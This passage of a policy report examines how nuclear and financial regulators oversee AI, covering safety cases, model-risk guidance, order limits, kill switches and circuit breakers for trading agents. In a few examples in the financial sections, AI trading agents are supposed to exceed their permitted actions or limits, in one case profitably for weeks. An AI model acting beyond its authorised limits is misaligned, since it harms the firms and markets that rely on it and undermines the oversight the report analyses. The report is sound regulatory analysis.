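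AI fits these standards more easily as a tool for designing a safety system than as part of one. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2 also cover the tools that developers use to make safety software. The regulators would consider whether a tool could introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether people could verify its output by other means. If an AI tool suggests a pressure limit for the trip program, engineers can verify the limit with a conventional calculation, and the trip program contains no AI.

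### British safety cases and American rules

In Britain, the operator has to write its own safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether the argument and evidence are good enough. The law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An operator can therefore propose an unusual technology, but it has to explain why a safer option would not be practicable.

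The three regulators give the example of an AI-controlled machine that could take over from workers who handle radioactive material through gloves built into a sealed box. The machine might damage the box, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid. The designers would still have to plan how to recover if the machine failed.

American nuclear regulations leave room for AI, although the American system is usually described as more prescriptive. The NRC's regulations are detailed, and its regulatory guides describe methods it will accept. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, the Southwest Research Institute found that most of the regulations require an action without specifying that a person must do it. Most also leave the choice of calculation method open.

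The two exceptions are models of emergency core cooling and models of how easily reactor materials fracture. The regulations require both to be physics-based and to have particular features. A surrogate model that had only learned to imitate a cooling simulation would probably not qualify, however accurate it was.

A safety case can adapt to a new technology more easily than detailed rules can, but its quality depends heavily on the people who write and review it. A skilled author can make weak evidence sound convincing. Detailed rules make it easier to predict what a regulator will accept, but an applicant can follow all of them and still miss a danger nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

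The two systems may also lead to different decisions about the same AI product. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that one regulator's acceptance of a use of AI does not bind the others, although they intend to harmonise their approaches as far as practicable.

### The three regulators' advice

The regulators' 2024 paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, is the most detailed joint statement of their views. According to its disclaimer, it represents neither requirements nor guidance, so it has no legal force and an operator cannot cite compliance with it as proof that a system is acceptable. It is still a good indication of what inspectors are likely to ask.

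The paper advises operators to use the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean not using AI. If an operator wants AI, it should find the closest existing standards and identify what they leave out. For an AI adviser in a control room, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest starting with standards on control rooms, software safety and classification. Where those standards do not fit, the operator would need other protections, which might be conventional systems that the standards fully cover.

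System boundaries limit what information the AI receives and what it can affect. If a conventional program restricts the AI's output to a safe range, as in the earlier example of a reactor with a wrong power forecast, people can trust that program instead of the AI. The regulators also prefer several small modules to one large model, because engineers can trace a fault to one module and isolate it.

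Operators may be tempted to reuse modules elsewhere. The regulators describe a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role. A plant might want to use the same system in a room full of safety equipment. But if the lighting, machinery or likely kinds of smoke are different there, the system's record in the auxiliary building is weak evidence that it will detect fires in the room.

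After installation, the operator should watch for two kinds of deterioration: data drift, where the training data no longer represent the plant's current data, and model drift, where the model no longer represents the process it is supposed to predict. The paper recommends automated monitoring for both, although model drift may not be detectable until the actual outcomes are known.

Retraining can correct drift, but it can also introduce new errors. The regulators want operators to choose the new data and tests carefully and to keep the system within a change control process agreed in advance. A model that keeps learning while in use is hard to fit into such a process, because its updates take effect without review. An operator could instead let the model learn offline and install a new version only after testing it.

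### The American gap assessment

In June 2023, the NRC began checking whether its rules would work for AI. The Southwest Research Institute prepared the resulting report, which covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. According to the NRC's summary, the report found the framework "generally sufficient", though more guidance may help in some areas. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes Matt Dennis, the senior data scientist who leads much of this work, as calling the regulations "fairly flexible".

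The researchers asked separately whether a guide would allow the use of AI and whether it would help someone evaluate that use. A rule can be flexible enough to permit an AI forecast without giving a reviewer any way to decide whether the forecast is reliable, so the descriptions above don't show that the NRC is ready to assess any AI system.

The researchers found possible gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight groups. The largest group concerns periodic testing and monitoring, which many guides assume a person will carry out. Others concern start-up tests that do not mention AI, calculations that AI might perform, and training for operators whose role has changed. Another covers keeping control rooms fit for people to work in. If AI ran the plant alone, this guidance might need to focus on protecting the equipment instead.

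Nuclear Engineering International also reports the researchers' advice that, to fail safely, a system should recognise inputs very different from its training data, identify abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading. These checks would not catch every serious error, because a wrong forecast can look normal.

A working group at the NRC then considered what to write. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists four subjects on which the researchers had recommended guidance:

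- the quality of data;
- testing for rare events;
- safe failure in safety systems;
- the testing and documentation of predictions.

The researchers had also recommended studying other agencies' work and running a pilot programme.

The group preferred staff reports, interim guidance, a desk guide for staff or a single general guide on AI. It was less keen on revising the 71 guides one at a time, relying on industry standards, making new regulations or changing nothing. It recommended that each part of the NRC start with the uses of AI it expects and choose the type of document that suits them.

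This makes sense because inspectors and cyber security specialists need different advice, but companies may wait years for guidance on less common uses. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether a submission is complete, and said early meetings with the NRC had helped.

To practice reviewing an AI application, the NRC worked with Argonne and Sandia National Laboratories to prepare and evaluate a mock submission for a machine-learning safety application that monitors the condition of equipment. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the exercise. The team presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

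In October 2025, the NRC planned to develop its AI framework further over the next 12 months. More than a year later, the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) page lists accomplishments including a steering committee, a strategic plan and a September workshop, but no guidance for plants that want to use AI. Applicants probably still have to work from the general rules and ask the NRC's staff how those rules apply.

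The page's title uses "super intelligence" because the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with that term in its communications, following an executive order of 29 September 2026. The new term covers the same technologies, so it can refer to a small model that monitors one pump.

### International advice and missing standards

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 report describes regulatory requirements for AI as "nascent". The report collects expert opinion and does not represent a consensus of the agency's member states. Its main recommendation for regulators is a graded approach, with stricter requirements for AI whose failure would do more harm.

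The IAEA recommends that operators give AI more independence only as they gain experience with it. A system might first make recommendations while staff run the plant as usual, then act under supervision, and eventually act alone. The operator should decide in advance what performance would justify each step. This is a sensible way to find common errors, but a year of good recommendations in normal operation would be little evidence of how the system would behave in an accident.

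The report is less clear about AI in reactor control. In one passage it recommends isolating AI from safety-critical systems such as reactor control, but elsewhere it says that AI for reactor control should have strict limits and AI for emergency shutdown should have a backup. Isolation is the safer advice for now, because there is no accepted way to show how rarely such AI would fail.

The report also says that nuclear plants usually put explainability ahead of predictive accuracy, where explainability means how well people can understand why a model gave an answer. This can be reasonable if engineers can check the explanation against other evidence. But the experiments described earlier show that explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. A plant that accepts a less accurate model because it is easier to explain should test whether the explanations help its staff catch more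 errors.

Experts from several countries reached a more cautious conclusion in RegLab, the anomaly detection exercise mentioned earlier. RegLab is a regulatory sandbox, run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, where people can work through a new technology before anyone applies to use it. Participants wrote a mock safety case for the anomaly detector, then examined it in two workshops.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises the view that explanations are essential, but not enough on their own for high-stakes uses. Under this view, the AI should justify its answers in a form that people can measure and audit.

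Participants asked for representative data, since even years of readings from normal operation may contain no examples of the faults that the detector is meant to find. Nuclear News reports that they also suggested independent verification and records that let auditors trace each item to its source.

Giving regulators live plant data could help them, but participants worried that it might also shift legal responsibility. If an AI system warned the operator and the regulator at the same time and neither acted, it might be unclear who should have acted.

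RegLab recommended working groups to develop guidance, including standards for verifying AI, practical limits on its use and better training for developers and plant staff. This suggests that no nuclear standard for AI had been widely accepted by the spring of 2026. General AI standards exist, such as ISO/IEC 5338, which describes processes for managing an AI system throughout its life. But Dennis reported in 2025 that existing AI standards did not readily fill the gaps in American guidance.

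### Cutting turbine maintenance

The earlier example of an AI that recommends less turbine maintenance shows how these rules would work together. A turbine makes electricity and does not protect the reactor, so the operator may class the AI as nonsafety and put it at level 1 on the NRC's scale. But a turbine fault can trip the reactor, so bad advice could affect safety. Level 2 is therefore the better choice, and a person should vet each recommendation.

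The existing American maintenance rule would cover at least part of this problem. It requires plants to monitor how effective their maintenance is, as Iyengar, an NRC branch chief, explains. It also applies to nonsafety equipment whose failure could trip the reactor, so the operator has to monitor much of the turbine equipment with or without AI.

However, counting trips is a slow way to find out that the AI gives bad advice. Suppose turbine faults trip a reactor once every two years on average, and the AI's recommendations double that rate. Managers investigate if there are at least three such trips in two years. If trips occur independently, they will notice the change in only about 32% of two-year periods. They will also investigate in about 8% of periods when the rate has not changed. Worn parts may take years to fail, so the rate might not rise until long after the plant cut maintenance.

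Following the regulators' advice on simplicity, the operator could first check whether an ordinary analysis of maintenance records would find the same savings. If it still wanted AI, it could set these limits:

1. The AI may not remove any task that prevents a known cause of reactor trips.
2. It may lengthen the time between other tasks by no more than a quarter at once.
3. Where the plant has two similar pumps, staff try the change on one and keep the old schedule on the other.
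4. Staff measure vibration and oil quality, which can reveal wear before a failure.
5. After any retraining, engineers compare the new model's recommendations with the old ones before anyone acts on them.

In Britain, the operator would also have to check its safety case. If the case assumes no more than one reactor trip a year, and the new schedule could lead to two, the operator has to revise the case or keep the maintenance. In either country, the IAEA advises telling the regulator about the AI, even if the operator thinks its licence is unaffected.

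### Licence documents written by AI

AI can also introduce errors into a plant long before it operates, even if the plant itself will not use AI. An application for a nuclear licence describes the plant's design and the evidence that it is safe. If an AI system helping to write the application copies a pressure limit wrongly or leaves out the conditions under which a calculation is valid, engineers may later build equipment or write procedures from the wrong information.

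In March 2026, the US Department of Energy announced that AI had converted a safety analysis into a 208-page licensing document in one day. The same work normally takes a team four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. The department worked with two national laboratories, Microsoft, the AI company Everstar and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. FedScoop calls the document a licence application, but Nuclear News specifies that the tool generated one chapter.

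FedScoop reports how much time the AI saved but not how many errors it made. Without an error count, nobody can tell whether the document was better or worse than one written by people. The task was also easier than writing a new safety analysis, because the engineering work already existed.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra have criticised this use of AI for the AI Now Institute. Khlaaf sees AI-generated safety analysis as part of a move away from human control. The criticism is worth taking seriously partly because engineers often find problems while they write. An engineer who has to explain why a pump will work after a pipe breaks may notice that the broken pipe would flood the pump's motor. If AI writes a fluent explanation for her, she may never work through the problem.

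Supporters can reply that experts will review everything the AI writes. Nicholas Buggs, an enterprise architect at the NRC, told a symposium that the agency's experts are "always validating, always looking at the outputs". He was describing the NRC's use of AI in general, not answering Khlaaf and Guerra.

Careful review would take some of the time that AI saves, but not all of it. At ten minutes a page, one expert would need about 35 hours for 208 pages, which is still much less than several weeks of work for a team. But the reviewer would have to compare the text with the original analysis, since a wrong number in a well-written paragraph may look plausible. As with other AI advice, people are likely to check less carefully after many pages without finding a mistake.

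The regulator's own review should provide another check, but the NRC says it also uses AI to strengthen its reviews of complex licence applications. If the applicant and the regulator use the same underlying model, the review may miss the same kind of mistake that the model made in the draft. The NRC could reduce this risk if its staff independently recalculated a sample of the most important results.

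British organisations are considering similar uses. A proposal in the Nuclear Institute's *AI4Nuclear* calls for guidance on using generative AI to write technical documents and support safety cases. One useful requirement would be to link every number in an AI-drafted document to the calculation it came from. Conventional software could then find copying errors, and experts could spend their time checking whether each calculation applies to the plant.

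## Financial rules and standards for AI

A nuclear operator has to satisfy its regulator that a plant is safe before starting the reactor, but a trading firm doesn't have to show that the market is safe before trading, because no firm controls what the others do. Financial authorities instead divide the oversight, with bank supervisors examining how firms manage their models, securities regulators setting rules for the systems that send orders, and central banks monitoring the stability of the whole market.

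The rules on order systems are the most specific and the easiest to enforce. Guidance on models is looser, especially in the United States, and authorities are still discussing what to do about the combined effect of many AI traders.

### How American banks should manage their models

Model risk is the potential for loss from decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is known as SR 26-2 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

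The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. This includes a neural network that forecasts loan defaults, but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. JPMorgan's 2012 risk model would count even though it ran on spreadsheets, because it was statistical. Knight Capital's order router would not count, so a bank could follow the guidance closely and still have a router with the same fault.

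How much checking a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, measured for example by the size of the portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models used to manage financial risk or meet a legal requirement generally rank higher. If a bank judges a model immaterial, the bank may only need to keep the model on a list and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

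This measure is based on the bank's own business, but a model that is minor for a bank can be important for a market. Suppose a bank with $500 billion in assets lets a model build a $50 million position in a small company's shares, which normally trade at a volume of $10 million a day. The position is only 0.01% of the bank's assets, but it equals five days of normal trading in the shares, and selling it quickly could sharply lower their price.

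Effective challenge means critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. They need enough expertise to find the flaws, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank for others to act on what they find. JPMorgan's reviewers had warned that the spreadsheet process was error prone, so they probably lacked the standing to get it fixed.

Reviewers normally validate a model before the bank first uses it. They examine its design, assumptions and data, and compare its outputs with what later happened, as supervisors do when they count the days on which a bank's losses exceed its forecast. Monitoring continues after that because customers, products and markets change. The agencies accept that reviewers may be unable to assess the theory behind some models, and suggest measuring how interpretable those models are or comparing them with other models.

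In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validation, but it should then consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. It should also validate models it buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The agencies warn that substantial risk can remain after rigorous validation, which fits the evidence on rare failures and changed conditions.

Banks should also assess their models together, since several may share data, assumptions or methods. Suppose a bank uses one forecast of house prices to approve mortgages, value collateral and price mortgage bonds. If the forecast is too high, the bank might lose $30 million on each activity. Each loss would be within that activity's $50 million limit, but the total would be $90 million.

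This assessment stops at the edge of the bank, so it would not show that nine other banks had bought the same forecast.

### What changed from 2011

Much of the older guidance survives, including effective challenge and the advice on combined risk. Most of the changes give banks more freedom:

- The 2011 definition of a model did not require the method to be complex, so it covered more simple tools.
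- In 2011 the agencies told banks to review each model at least once a year. Now the timing depends on the model and its use.
- The $30 billion threshold is new, although a smaller bank may still need the guidance if it relies heavily on complex models.
- The agencies now state in the guidance that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it.

CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, describes the result as a materiality-based approach.

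The last change is smaller than it looks, because SR 11-7 was also guidance and the agencies had already adopted the same position on guidance in general in 2021. They can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who finds that a bank skipped a validation can therefore object only by connecting the omission to a legal breach or a real danger to the bank, which is harder to do before the bank has had a loss.

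### The agents left out

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because these systems are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers other machine-learned models. A trading system can combine a conventional machine-learned forecasting model with a language model that decides how to act on the forecasts. The guidance then applies to the forecasting model but not to the language model.

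The exclusion came at an awkward time because the OCC expected in its spring 2026 report that banks might extend generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions" (Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). The OCC also warned in the report that the industry was still working out how to validate such systems.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that in April the three agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still only a plan in July, according to CRA, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by late November. The FDIC did publish a request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that it concerned examinations of banks' information technology.

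In June, unnamed sources told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks whether they had kill switches for AI, but were not yet prescribing any controls (CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October, regulators were also asking how banks approve an AI agent's actions and stop it from exceeding its authority, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

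The OCC then filled part of the gap on its own on 4 November, when it gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the official term that it and the NRC now use for AI. The framework covers banks' market activities as well as lending and payments. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. In its example, a basic rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

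Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the OCC's four illustrative tiers of AI use. Tier 4 is for uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or the bank's finances, so a trading agent that acts without approval would probably belong there.

A bank can start by writing down testable limits on what an agent may do, such as "holds no more than $50 million of shares and sends no more than 20 orders a second" rather than "trades shares responsibly." Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that examiners may treat any action outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. Treating it that way is useful for trading, where an agent may break its limits profitably for weeks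 before it loses money.

The OCC also recognises that ordinary validation may not be enough for a system that gives different answers to similar prompts or depends on another company's frequently updated model. It suggests circuit breakers, limits on how quickly an agent can act and ways to suspend it, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. A human reviewer should be able to stop the system in practice, so merely clicking an approval button would provide little oversight.

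The OCC specifies that the framework does not require banks to add up their AI risks, whereas the April guidance, SR 26-2, treats combined assessment as sound practice for other models. A bank that assesses each agent separately could miss errors the agents share.

The framework is also only advice to examiners at one agency, and it creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown describes its language as largely permissive, with many statements about what a bank "may" or "could" do.

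### Britain and Canada

The main British and Canadian guidance on models does not exclude generative AI. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, set out its expectations in a statement called SS1/23. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025.

| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
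| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to calculate their capital needs with their own models | All federally regulated banks and insurers |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded, and a model's output may be qualitative | Not excluded, and the definition of a model names AI methods |
| Takes effect | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |

SR 26-2 defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, so a language model that reads a company's accounts and writes "sell" might not have qualified even without the exclusion. It could qualify in Britain, where a model's output can be a judgement in words. The British supervisor also wants banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods that are not models.

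British banks must also name a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk. That gives the supervisor a particular person to question when nobody acts on a reviewer's warning. American banks decide for themselves how to divide these responsibilities.

SS1/23 and E-23 set expectations for how to manage models but don't set a maximum rate of wrong forecasts. A British bank can meet all the expectations in SS1/23 and still use a model that fails in the next crisis. The broader scope makes it more likely that someone at the bank has looked for the weakness, but it doesn't prove that the model works.

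### Rules for the systems that send orders

The SEC has a binding rule for brokers that send orders to exchanges, whether the orders are their own or their customers'. It adopted the market access rule, 15c3-5, in 2010, and its case against Knight Capital rested on it. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's systems must

- reject it if it would take the customer, or the broker, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
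- reject it if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to duplicate an earlier order;
- block it if it would break a rule that applies before a trade takes place.

Suppose a broker caps each order at $1 million and a fund's total exposure at $20 million. A faulty AI agent tries to place 400 orders, each for $100,000 of shares. Each order passes the size check, but together they would total $40 million, so the exposure limit stops the agent after 200 orders.

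A broker cannot rely on a fund to run these checks, because the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The SEC lets the broker set the limits, provided they are reasonable. If the broker in the example had set the fund's limit at $2 billion, it would have let all 400 orders through. Brokers have a commercial reason to avoid low limits, since a fund that keeps reaching them may move to another broker. The rule also applies only to securities, so it would not have covered the futures contracts at the centre of the 2010 Flash Crash.

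The European Union's standard, RTS 6, covers in more detail how firms develop and run trading programs. It has applied since 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must test a new or substantially changed algorithm away from the live market, check that it works properly with the exchange's systems, and then introduce it under preset limits, such as on order values and positions. The firm must also review its systems every year, which includes testing them with twice as many messages as they handled at the busiest moment of the previous six months.

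Once an algorithm is trading, the firm must set limits on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages. It must also count how often a strategy repeats and, at a set number, stop it until a member of staff turns it back on. This throttle is well suited to stopping an AI agent stuck in a loop, and Knight's router would have hit such a limit quickly.

Staff must also monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. Five seconds is still a long time for a fast trading program, so the automatic limits have to stop most problems. A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders at every exchange.

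Cancelling an AI agent's orders does not undo its completed trades. Suppose an agent buys $30 million of one company's shares and intends to bet the same amount against a competitor. If staff stop it after the purchase but before the bet, the firm is left with $30 million of shares and no protection against a fall in the whole market. The firm needs a plan for closing the position as well as a button that stops new trades.

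RTS 6 predates trading agents built on language models, and some of its terms fit them poorly. For example, it requires new tests when an algorithm changes substantially, but a model that learns every night has no clear point at which this happens, and a year of small updates could make it trade very differently. A firm could avoid this problem by installing new versions only after testing them, as nuclear plants do.

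Testing also cannot reproduce the rest of the market. A firm has to check that its algorithm will not contribute to disorderly trading and will keep working under stress. It can test the algorithm against recorded prices or a simulator, but not against its competitors' actual programs.

### "Wait and see"

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It called for AI-specific stress tests to check how firms would cope with a market shock that AI had caused or made worse.

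The Bank replied with a letter on 1 April, which Breeden later cited as an account of a "considerable programme of work" over several years, including the regular surveys of how firms use AI. The letter is a fair answer to the charge that the Bank had done nothing, but a weaker answer to the complaint that its work had produced few new safeguards, because surveying firms' use of trading agents does not limit that use.

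Breeden's June speech moved partway towards the committee's position. She argued that the question for authorities had widened from whether firms can use models well to whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do. Existing rules, she said, "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She raised the possibility of writing public policy aims into agents' objectives, and of safeguards such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI caused a financial meltdown.

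She presented these as ideas to explore with simulations such as Project Logos, and did not propose a rule. The Bank already has some experience with multi-round stress exercises, in which firms learn how others reacted and then decide again. A conventional stress test applies the same fall in prices to every bank and adds up the losses, so it can miss the further fall that the banks' own sales would cause.

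A kill switch that stops all AI trading programs could make a fall in share prices worse. Suppose AI programs are placing orders to sell $50 million of shares a minute and buy $60 million, while everyone else is placing orders to sell $50 million and buy $25 million. Sell orders exceed buy orders by $15 million a minute. If the authorities stop the AI programs, the gap grows to $25 million. The switch would help only if the AI programs as a group were selling more than they bought. The authorities would need to know that within minutes, and to know which orders came from AI.

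Halting trading for everyone avoids that problem, but markets can already do that. The ability to see which programs are selling may be a more useful new power.

In November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr also warned that AI could lead to herding and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. In a Federal Reserve survey published days earlier, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence of concern about trading forecasts, because it also covers worries about cyberattacks, borrowing by AI companies and a fall in their share prices.

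International standards are also at an early stage. On 10 June the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from large economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The FSB cannot make law, so its practices will bind firms only where national authorities turn them into rules. A week later, the leaders of the G7 countries asked their finance ministers and central banks to discuss the risks further.

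### One agent at a bank, another at a hedge fund

Suppose a national bank and a hedge fund in the United States use the same AI trading agent. A machine-learned model forecasts share prices, a language model reads the news and decides what to trade, and ordinary software sends the orders. Each firm lets the agent hold up to $50 million of shares. The hedge fund trades for profit. American banks are generally not allowed to speculate with their own money, so the bank uses the agent to hedge contracts it has sold to customers.

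The bank should be able to show OCC examiners that independent experts have validated the forecasting model and can get it changed. Examiners may also use the November framework to ask what the language model agent is allowed to do, who is responsible for it and how staff would shut it down. Neither document is binding, but examiners visit regularly and can act on unsafe practices, so the bank has good reason to prepare answers.

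Bank examiners don't supervise the hedge fund, and it does not have to show any regulator in advance that its forecasts are accurate. Its investors and lenders may ask for evidence, but they have to rely largely on what the fund tells them. A large fund's manager also reports borrowing and positions confidentially to the SEC, which helps the authorities see risks but doesn't test the agent.

| What someone has to show | The bank's agent | The hedge fund's agent |
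|---|---|---|
| The forecasts are good enough | The bank's validators, to OCC examiners | The fund, to investors and lenders who ask |
| The agent keeps to its permitted actions | The bank, to OCC examiners | The fund, to its own managers |
| Orders stay within set limits | The broker that sends them, to the SEC | The broker that sends them, to the SEC |
| The market is safe if many firms use the same agent | Nobody | Nobody |

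In the European Union, RTS 6 would require the bank to test the agent and have a kill function, and national securities regulators could ask for the evidence. RTS 6 would also apply to the hedge fund's manager if the manager were a direct member of an exchange. Otherwise the fund would probably trade through a broker, which would have to check the fund and apply its own limits to the fund's orders.

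The broker's limit is therefore the main outside check on the hedge fund's agent, but it doesn't cap the fund's total positions across brokers. If the fund uses three brokers and each allows it $50 million, a fault in the fund's own software could let the agent build $150 million of positions without exceeding any broker's limit. The bank's software could have the same fault, but its examiners can ask to see all the bank's positions together.

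The last row of the table shows the largest gap. Stricter versions of the other rules would not be enough to close it alone, because both firms could prove everything else perfectly and still sell the same shares in the same minute.

### How binding the rules should be

Supporters of flexible guidance can cite a recent case in which some banks treated advice as a checklist. In 2023 the American agencies issued guidance on managing outside suppliers. They now want to replace it, partly because some banks took it as a set of requirements and applied heavy checks to every supplier, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. The agencies also think the guidance discouraged banks from working with newer companies.

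A rule that required the same full review of every model would leave less time for the most important ones, where errors are most dangerous. Suppose a bank's validation team has 2,000 hours a year for 100 models. If it treats them equally, each gets 20 hours. If it instead spends 150 hours on each of the ten most important, it still has more than five hours for each of the others.

Small banks have a similar complaint. Randall (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for lighter requirements for smaller institutions. Flexible guidance is also quicker to write. The OCC went from excluding agents to publishing a framework for them in less than seven months, and it expects to keep revising the framework.

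Flexible rules rely on banks to assess their own models, and banks have reasons to be lenient. A bank that rates a model as immaterial saves the cost of checking it, while other firms would bear much of the loss if the model contributed to a market crash.

Some critics want Congress or the agencies to change course. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, objects that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants the agencies to drop recent policies that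 make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Her argument is mainly about cyberattacks, but those policies would also make it harder for examiners to challenge a bad forecasting model.

The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of rules. Methods for testing AI are changing too fast for detailed law, and a rule that required one of today's tests could soon force firms to do pointless work. Limits on what a program may do stay useful for much longer. The SEC wrote the market access rule long before anyone built a trading agent on a language model, and it still covers that agent's orders without amendment. Regulators could therefore require position limits, order limits and tested kill functions for every large automated trader, including hedge funds, while leaving firms some choice in how they validate their forecasts.

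Such limits would still apply to one firm at a time. To deal with shared models, authorities first need to know how common they are. They could require large trading firms to report which underlying model each agent uses, who supplies the model and how much money the agent controls. If 40 firms were found to run agents on the same model, a central bank could include that model's sudden failure in a stress test.
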